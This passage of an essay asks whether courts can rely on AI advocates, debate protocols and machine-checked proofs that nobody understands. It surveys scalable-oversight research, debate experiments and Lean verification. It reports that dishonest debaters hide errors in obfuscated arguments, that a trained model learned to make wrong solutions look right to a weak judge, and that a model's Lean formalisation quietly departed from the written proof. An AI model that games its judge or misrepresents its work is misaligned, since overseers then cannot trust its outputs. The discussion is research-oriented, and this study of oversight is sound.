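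"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument, but if each AI made its best objection at every turn, the side that runs out of replies was probably wrong. Similarly, an amateur who can't choose good moves in Go can still read the final score of a game between two professionals.

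The same idea could save the judge in the patent case a lot of work. The AI advocate states what its first 2,000 steps establish, and the opponent says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. They keep halving the disputed part this way, and twelve halvings narrow 4,000 steps to one, since 2 to the power of 12 is 4,096. The judge then checks only that step, and she may not need to understand every word in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied, where the debaters narrow their dispute to one inference whose logic she can check. They expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough at judging this way.

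The method requires an opponent that knows which half contains the mistake and is about as strong as the advocate, since otherwise the advocate could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues also point out that their debaters, unlike the parties to a lawsuit, choose what to argue and may even agree with each other, so neither has to defend a falsehood. An AI advocate in court has to argue for whoever hired it.

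### Errors nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated tricky physics questions, those defending wrong answers found many ways to cheat. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning was more convenient. Under new rules written to stop the cheating, the organisers would save a copy of an AI debater whenever it made a statement. The opponent could later question that copy, which would not know how the debate had gone since. A court could use this rule with AI advocates but not with barristers, who cannot be copied.

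The researchers found no rule that would stop obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that even a capable opponent cannot locate. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number is the product of smaller ones without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who says the number has no such factors can split this into two claims, that there are none below some point and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but would have to find a factor to say which, and for a large enough number nobody knows a practical way to do that.

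The physics debaters did something similar with ordinary language. They supported a wrong answer with a claim that sounded relevant and had roughly an even chance of being false, then supported that claim with others of the same kind. After enough of these claims, some were false and made the wrong answer easy to defend, but neither debater knew which ones.

In the patent case, if each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the whole argument has only about a 2% chance of being sound and contains four errors on average. A 95% chance would require an error rate of about one in 78,000. Suppose the other side's engineers are sure from long experience that the conclusion is wrong. If there are four errors and they check 200 steps at random, they have only about a 19% chance of finding one.

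An honest debater who cannot find the flaw in an argument can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but an opponent facing a sound argument could say the same. Barnes and Christiano stress how alike the two situations look to the judge. Every step she checks in the sound argument is right, and so is nearly every step she checks in the flawed one. If she gives weight to the complaint, she will reject long arguments that are sound, and if she ignores it, she will accept obfuscated ones.

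Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough that random checks would find an error, or robust enough to survive several errors. A case based on ten independent witnesses may be robust, but a chain of 4,000 necessary steps is neither small nor robust.

### Making the advocate find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which one AI, the prover, makes an argument, and its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the error.

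1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator says how likely that answer is to be true.
2. The prover divides its case into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true, without having to say which one is false.
4. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
5. The prover divides that claim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

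The prover earns points by correctly saying whether the estimator's probability for a claim is too high or too low, measured against the estimator's later probabilities for the claim's parts or, in the last round, against the person's judgment.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can say that the whole case fails and that each claim is 90% likely to be true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate was only ten points too low and the prover gains very little. The prover is now at a disadvantage because it doesn't know where the error is. This resembles a burden of proof that lets a judge rule against an AI advocate without finding a mistake in its argument.

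The scheme assumes, among other things, that an honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim it might have to defend. The prover's argument must also be what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the conclusion. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, a majority of the rest would still find that it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence to be stable too. That seems right for a claim about a car accident with several witnesses, but the 4,000-step argument is very unstable, because a slight doubt about each step becomes an overwhelming doubt about the conclusion.

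The prover would therefore lose even if its 4,000-step argument were sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which is reasonable when training an AI, but in court a party with a sound argument would lose its case.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The amount the theorem requires grows at least eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time. A court that used the scheme would have to give more computing power to the side attacking an argument than to the side making it, which is odd if equality of arms means equal resources.

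The theorem shows that honest answers earn the prover more points on average than dishonest ones, so training should favour honesty. It doesn't show that the judge reached the right answer in any particular debate, which is what a losing litigant wants to know. The theorem in the original 2025 version was wrong because the definition of stability was faulty. Three researchers found and corrected the fault, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

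### What 507 people decided

Early experiments often let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Debates of one or two turns had not helped judges answer questions about such stories, but longer debates between people did in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters were AI systems, and human judges did better than AI judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training AI debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. These experiments are a better model of a lawsuit in which one side has a secret document than of the patent case. A debater can settle a dispute about a story by quoting it, but the patent judge already has all the documents and needs help understanding them.

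Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did not use a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. One question was whether a supercomputer called Frontier could do a billion billion calculations a second or was only a step towards machines that could.

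The human judges were 507 people without expertise in these subjects, recruited online and divided among five versions of the experiment. They first chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In most versions, they then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one answer in three turns of up to 100 words. In another version, they questioned a single AI that defended one answer, which could be false. Everyone then chose again.

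| How the judges decided | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, after a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Alone, after questioning one AI advocate | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| After a debate and a group discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote of three, after a debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote of three weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

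In the first row, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the opposite, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But 53 correct answers out of 92 is still close to what coin tosses would give, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. Judges who began with a mistaken view of the general topic improved most, from 20% to 44%, but most were still wrong.

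Hearing a single advocate made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. This supports the old rule that a judge should hear both sides.

The voting results look best, but the groups of three never met. Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups and simple majority voting did so in 45, a difference too small to show that weighting helps. In the group discussions, two to four people talked online for up to ten minutes, and accuracy was no higher afterwards than just before. Real juries talk for much longer about much more evidence, so this does not prove that deliberation is useless. Confident judgments were more often correct. Across the debate and discussion versions, about 61% of all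 judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those in which the judge's confidence was at least 85.

AI judges gained less from debate. Without it, they chose the right answer about 80% of the time, probably because many of the facts were in their training data. After a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% and the small model Gemma fell from 72% to 48%. Panels of copies of one model did worse when they had to agree, and copies with the right answer gave way to a wrong majority more often than copies with the wrong answer gave way to a right one. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, which fits the general point that judges who share their errors cannot correct each other.

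### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second AI say whether it agreed. A weaker AI then judged the solution. The judge's score averaged how well it recognised correct solutions and incorrect ones. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard from both AIs than when it heard only from the proposer. In the other two, hearing from the second AI made no difference. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

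The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. Elasky and colleagues tested only five combinations, so they present these two conditions as a hypothesis. In the combinations where the critic did not help, judges checked far less once they had its opinion, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. Human judges do something similar when they choose between experts by their manner or qualifications. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. If human judges respond similarly, a court might learn more from one good critique and time to check it than from a long exchange between AI advocates.

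*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model learned to solve mathematics problems from the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, without seeing the correct answers. When the model trained alone, it learned to make wrong solutions look right, so the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers.

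This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. They think learning to exploit the judge is probably the default result of such training. They also accept that the limit keeps the critic from explaining some things properly. The maker of an AI advocate for court work would have a commercial reason to train it on judges' decisions, so it might run into the same problem.

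Less adversarial methods may do better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave expert-level questions to pairs of AI systems that initially disagreed, with a weaker AI as judge. When each system had to defend its first answer, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. When the two worked together to find the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer, the judge was right 62.1% of the time.

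English courts do something like this when they order opposing experts to meet and list what they agree on. Those experts owe a duty to the court, and Jiang and colleagues assume that their AI systems are also trying to find the truth. An AI advocate, however, would soon lose its clients if it conceded the main point. Their theory also implies that once the two AI systems agree, the outcome depends mostly on them and very little on the judge. The method may therefore improve accuracy largely by taking the decision away from the judge, and Estlund would ask what gives the AI systems the authority to make it.

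### From a quiz to a lawsuit

The 57.6% is not comparable with the estimates of about 87% for juries, because Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects and made the false answers plausible, while many trials are easy. The size of the improvement is more informative than the final score. But none of these experiments compared AI debaters with human lawyers arguing the same questions, and a court would need that comparison before letting AI advocates replace lawyers. Two competent barristers might match or exceed the 16-point gain over people's first guesses.

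The experiments with people also did not test the hardest problem, an error hidden among thousands of steps of reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are difficult because the facts are obscure, not because the reasoning is long, and that no expert checked the answers. A debater with 300 words has little room to hide an error. The best evidence from people on this problem is still the physics debates of 2020, where debaters who cheated often succeeded.

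A court cannot score its own trials the way researchers scored these debates, but it could try out AI advocates on old patent suits in which later tests settled what a device did. People who can't follow the arguments could still understand the results, as Estlund's theory requires. But suits that later evidence can settle may be the easier ones.

A defender of debate might appeal less to its accuracy than to how courts normally work. Judges usually decide only what the parties dispute. If a company admits that an older device existed, the judge treats that as true, and the company can't complain later that she never checked. So a party that could have attacked any of the 4,000 steps and chose step 2,311 has arguably accepted the others. The judge can explain why that attack failed, and the party has no right to reasons on the steps it did not dispute.

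This argument is fairly convincing if the losing side had an equal AI advocate that looked hard and found nothing else to object to. It is much weaker when the winning argument is obfuscated. An admission binds a party because the party knew what it was admitting, and an opponent who insists that one of the steps is wrong but can't say which has admitted nothing. Ordinary procedure has no good way to record that position. Under the prover–estimator rules, the opponent could state a small doubt about every step, and the AI advocate making the argument would then have to show that the doubts were unjustified.

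## Proofs and forecasts accepted without being understood

If a mathematical argument is written as computer code, a program can check every step and stop at a bad one. An opponent who is sure that one of 4,000 steps is wrong, but can't say which, could easily settle the matter this way. In 2026 mathematicians accepted AI proofs after such checks, before anyone had understood them. Weather forecasters rely on an AI model whose workings they can't follow, because the weather soon shows whether its forecasts were right. A court that adopts an AI advocate's argument usually has neither kind of check.

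### How a proof checker works

Lean, a widely used proof checker, takes a theorem and its proof, both written as code. Each step of the proof must follow by a rule of logic from the definitions, from a few basic assumptions called axioms, or from something already proved. For example, suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is by definition twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2*a* and 2*b*. A rule of arithmetic turns 2*a* + 2*b* into 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. Lean requires all of these steps, though a teacher might accept the proof with most of them left out.

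Someone who can't supply a step in a Lean proof can type the placeholder "sorry", and Lean will flag the gap. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which tested an AI system on a hundred conjectures, explains that unsound content can otherwise enter a proof only through an added axiom or a handful of special commands. A separate command lists every axiom a theorem relies on, which for ordinary mathematics should be just three standard ones.

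The patent judge tested 200 of the 4,000 steps, for a 5% chance of finding a single bad one. Lean would find it every time, unless Lean itself had a fault. It can also check proofs far too long for people to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026) puts the code at 17.4 million lines, which would take a person about 200 days to read at one line a second without sleep.

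### What people still have to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the program, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The real theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the post's version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

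A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, 290 results came with code, and in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

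People also need to read the definitions a proof relies on. The company Axiom produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a theorem with wrong definitions would probably be false.

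Finally, people have to trust the checker and be able to run it. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. When Anthropic asked the same blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory. The check then succeeded on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided, but a losing litigant might well object to a check run on a machine supplied by the party being checked.

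Even a perfect check of a formal proof doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0, while the original is 1. When asked to put this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who knew only that the code had passed would think the written proof was sound.

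Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One written lemma is stronger than the result in the matching code. They say that the code can't confirm the written proof, but they don't say that the proof is wrong. For mathematicians this is a nuisance, since the theorem is true either way. It would matter more in court, where the written explanation is all that the loser gets. A checked argument with an unchecked explanation has the same defect as the two-page summary of the 4,000 steps, because refuting the explanation would not overturn the result.

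### Two proofs from October 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems with many rules to satisfy at once. One example is assigning hotel rooms to guests under rules such as "if Ann is in room 3, Bob must be in room 5", where each guest's room fixes the other's. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can reliably tell a list whose rules can nearly all be satisfied from one where hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises it as the claim that such problems can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

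OpenAI's proof came with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the released proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's own model to assemble two key claims from pieces scattered through the text, and she described the central construction as "some alien craziness". Yet Aaronson already thought she could feel vindicated, because she had always believed the conjecture. According to Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow soon got a better-written version by asking Claude for one. Gasarch expects people to read, understand and rewrite the AI proofs eventually, but warns that this will take time.

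The other proof concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long used the theory without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones. They weren't working through the steps of the proof, since a computer can check that a formal proof is valid.

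The check was worth making because OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its proof relies on, a fault that proof checkers do not test for.

A judge could copy this division of labour. The committee did not need to follow the proof, but its members had to know the subject well enough to say what would count as Yang–Mills theory. That expertise qualified them to judge the theorem, but it did not settle who should decide when others could see the proof. The committee held back material while it worked. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens*, reported that 1,147 pages of it would have to wait until after the Lean version, and mathematicians complained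 about the withholding. On 25 November the committee defended checking before release but conceded that the group applying such a policy should not set it. It published everything it still had, marked as unassessed, and called for the physics community to discuss the rules.

### Forecasts that the weather checks

Nobody can prove on Monday where a hurricane will be on Friday. But on Friday satellites and aircraft locate the storm, and anyone can measure how far off the forecast was. Forecasters can then compare each method's average error over a season.

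Forecasters trust Google DeepMind's hurricane model because they can measure its errors season after season. Suppose, with invented figures, that the official five-day forecasts miss a storm's position by an average of 200 miles and an AI model's miss by 140. Even people who know nothing about the weather can see from these two numbers which is the better guide.

Forecasters can rely on a record like this without knowing why the model predicted that a particular storm would turn north. *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) raises the point by asking whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a strong safety record. The forecasting record is a better guide to ordinary storms than to kinds the model has rarely encountered, but several things make it more trustworthy than any record a court could keep.

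Every storm forecast is scored, whether or not anyone complains, whereas a wrongful conviction counts as an error only if somebody exposes it. Storms arrive within days, so forecasters would soon notice if a model got worse. The score depends on where the storm went, not on whether the forecasters found the model convincing.

A forecast also leaves the decision to somebody else. If a mayor orders an evacuation because of it, residents can ask the mayor why, and "the most accurate model we have puts the storm here on Friday" is a good answer even if they don't know how the model works. A judge who relied on an AI system with an equally good record could give a similar answer, and the objection to her would be much weaker than in the patent case, but such a record is hard to obtain.

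### Why law has no proof checker

Suppose that Smith and Jones each submit a proof about the disputed loan to the proof checker Lean. Smith's premises are that a borrower who has repaid owes nothing and that Smith has repaid. Jones's are that a borrower who has not repaid must pay and that Smith has not repaid. Lean accepts both proofs because each conclusion follows from its premises. But the dispute is over whether Smith handed over the cash, which the court can learn only from people who may be lying or may have forgotten.

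The legal premises can be just as contested. In *FJL v TGO*, the South African case about the children's school, two judges made the same order but disagreed about what made circumstances "exceptional". Mathematicians who dislike a definition can choose another and prove a different theorem without harming anyone, but a court has to pick one meaning, and its choice may decide who wins.

To define "obvious" precisely enough for Lean, lawmakers would have to settle in advance whether inventions nobody has yet thought of deserve patents. They often choose open words because they can't foresee such cases and want judges to deal with them as they come. Translation is hard even in mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will ever stop and which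 no program can solve in every case. A result about all possible texts doesn't prove that any particular statute can't be translated, but the parties to a lawsuit are often fighting about the ambiguity itself.

Not every question in a lawsuit resists checking. A patent suit might raise all of these:

| Question | When someone can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the company file its appeal within the time limit? | At once, by counting the days |
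| Did the older device cool the liquid in the same way? | Later, by building and testing it |
| Did the inventor lie about when she had the idea? | Usually never, unless a document turns up |
| Would the invention have been obvious to a skilled engineer? | Never, except by asking more people for their opinion |

Risk scores like the one in Eric Loomis's case are closer to the hurricane forecasts, because researchers can check them against who reoffends. Most verdicts cannot be checked this way, and estimates of how often trials go wrong depend on assumptions about how judges and juries make mistakes.

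A proof checker could still help the patent judge. Suppose the AI advocate rewrites its argument in Lean, and 3,940 of the 4,000 steps turn out to be inferences and 60 to be premises about engineering or law. Lean checks the inferences, so the judge has to rule only on the premises. If each premise has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole argument is sound rises from 2% to 94%. But contested premises are less certain than that. If each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that the argument is sound falls to about 55%.

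The loser would also benefit. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so it could also list the 60 premises behind the ruling, and the loser could attack any of those premises with witnesses and ordinary arguments. The loser would then be better placed than Loomis, who could not find out how the program had weighed his record. The debate method, which narrows a dispute to a single step for the judge, is meant to offer a similar benefit. With either method, the judge may still have to decide a question like obviousness, which has no agreed answer.

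How well this would work depends on the argument. A step such as "an engineer would then have tried a thinner pipe" sounds like an inference, but Lean would treat it as another premise. If 2,000 of the steps were like this, the judge would be little better off.

### A video of the author

Mathematicians care whether anyone understands a proof, even one that has been checked, and in 2026 some of them began to write this into rules. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every submission to come with a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the result. AI may help to prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk and be visible in it. Reviewers don't have to watch, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

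STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the changes to AI, which has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers also wanted to control the number of submissions, so they limited each author to five. The two previous conferences received about 800 papers each, and the public list for 2027 shows 1,665 for STOC.

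Hiring committees face the same difficulty. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a group of theory faculty who ask committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test how thoroughly candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain a proof at a blackboard. Fortnow sees the appeal but worries, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), that judging papers by videos will hurt authors who aren't native speakers of English. Courts have a similar problem with witnesses, since a witness can be right and explain it badly.

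STOC's video requirement gives some support to the view that reasons matter for their own sake, since the field insists that a person be able to explain a result even though a machine can guarantee its correctness. The support is limited because many STOC submissions have no machine-checked proof, so the video is partly a filter for bad papers. The organisers also want a meeting place where speakers can answer questions, which requires speakers who can explain their papers. Similarly, a department that hires a mathematician wants a colleague and a teacher as well as theorems. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, treats understanding as something a community chooses to value, urging such bodies to decide which mathematical activities they want to encourage now that AI can do so much, and then to reward them.

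The rules also apply to people, not theorems. A poor video can keep a paper out of STOC, but it doesn't make the theorem false or stop anyone from using it. If anything, mathematicians' readiness to rely on checked proofs they haven't understood favours Volokh's view that we should judge the output and ignore the method, at least where a proof checker exists.

Some of what mathematicians want from understanding a proof carries over to law. Moshkovitz hopes to learn from the Unique Games proof, presumably so that its ideas can help with other problems. Similarly, the rival company wants to learn from the patent ruling whether its own patent is in danger. Neither can learn this from a certificate that the result is correct.

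The losing party has a different kind of claim to reasons. The Unique Games theorem hurt some careers, but it didn't require anyone to do anything. The patent ruling takes away a company's property, and bailiffs will enforce it if the company resists. Mathematical practice doesn't show what a court owes the losing party, because mathematicians never have to justify a theorem to the person it is used against.
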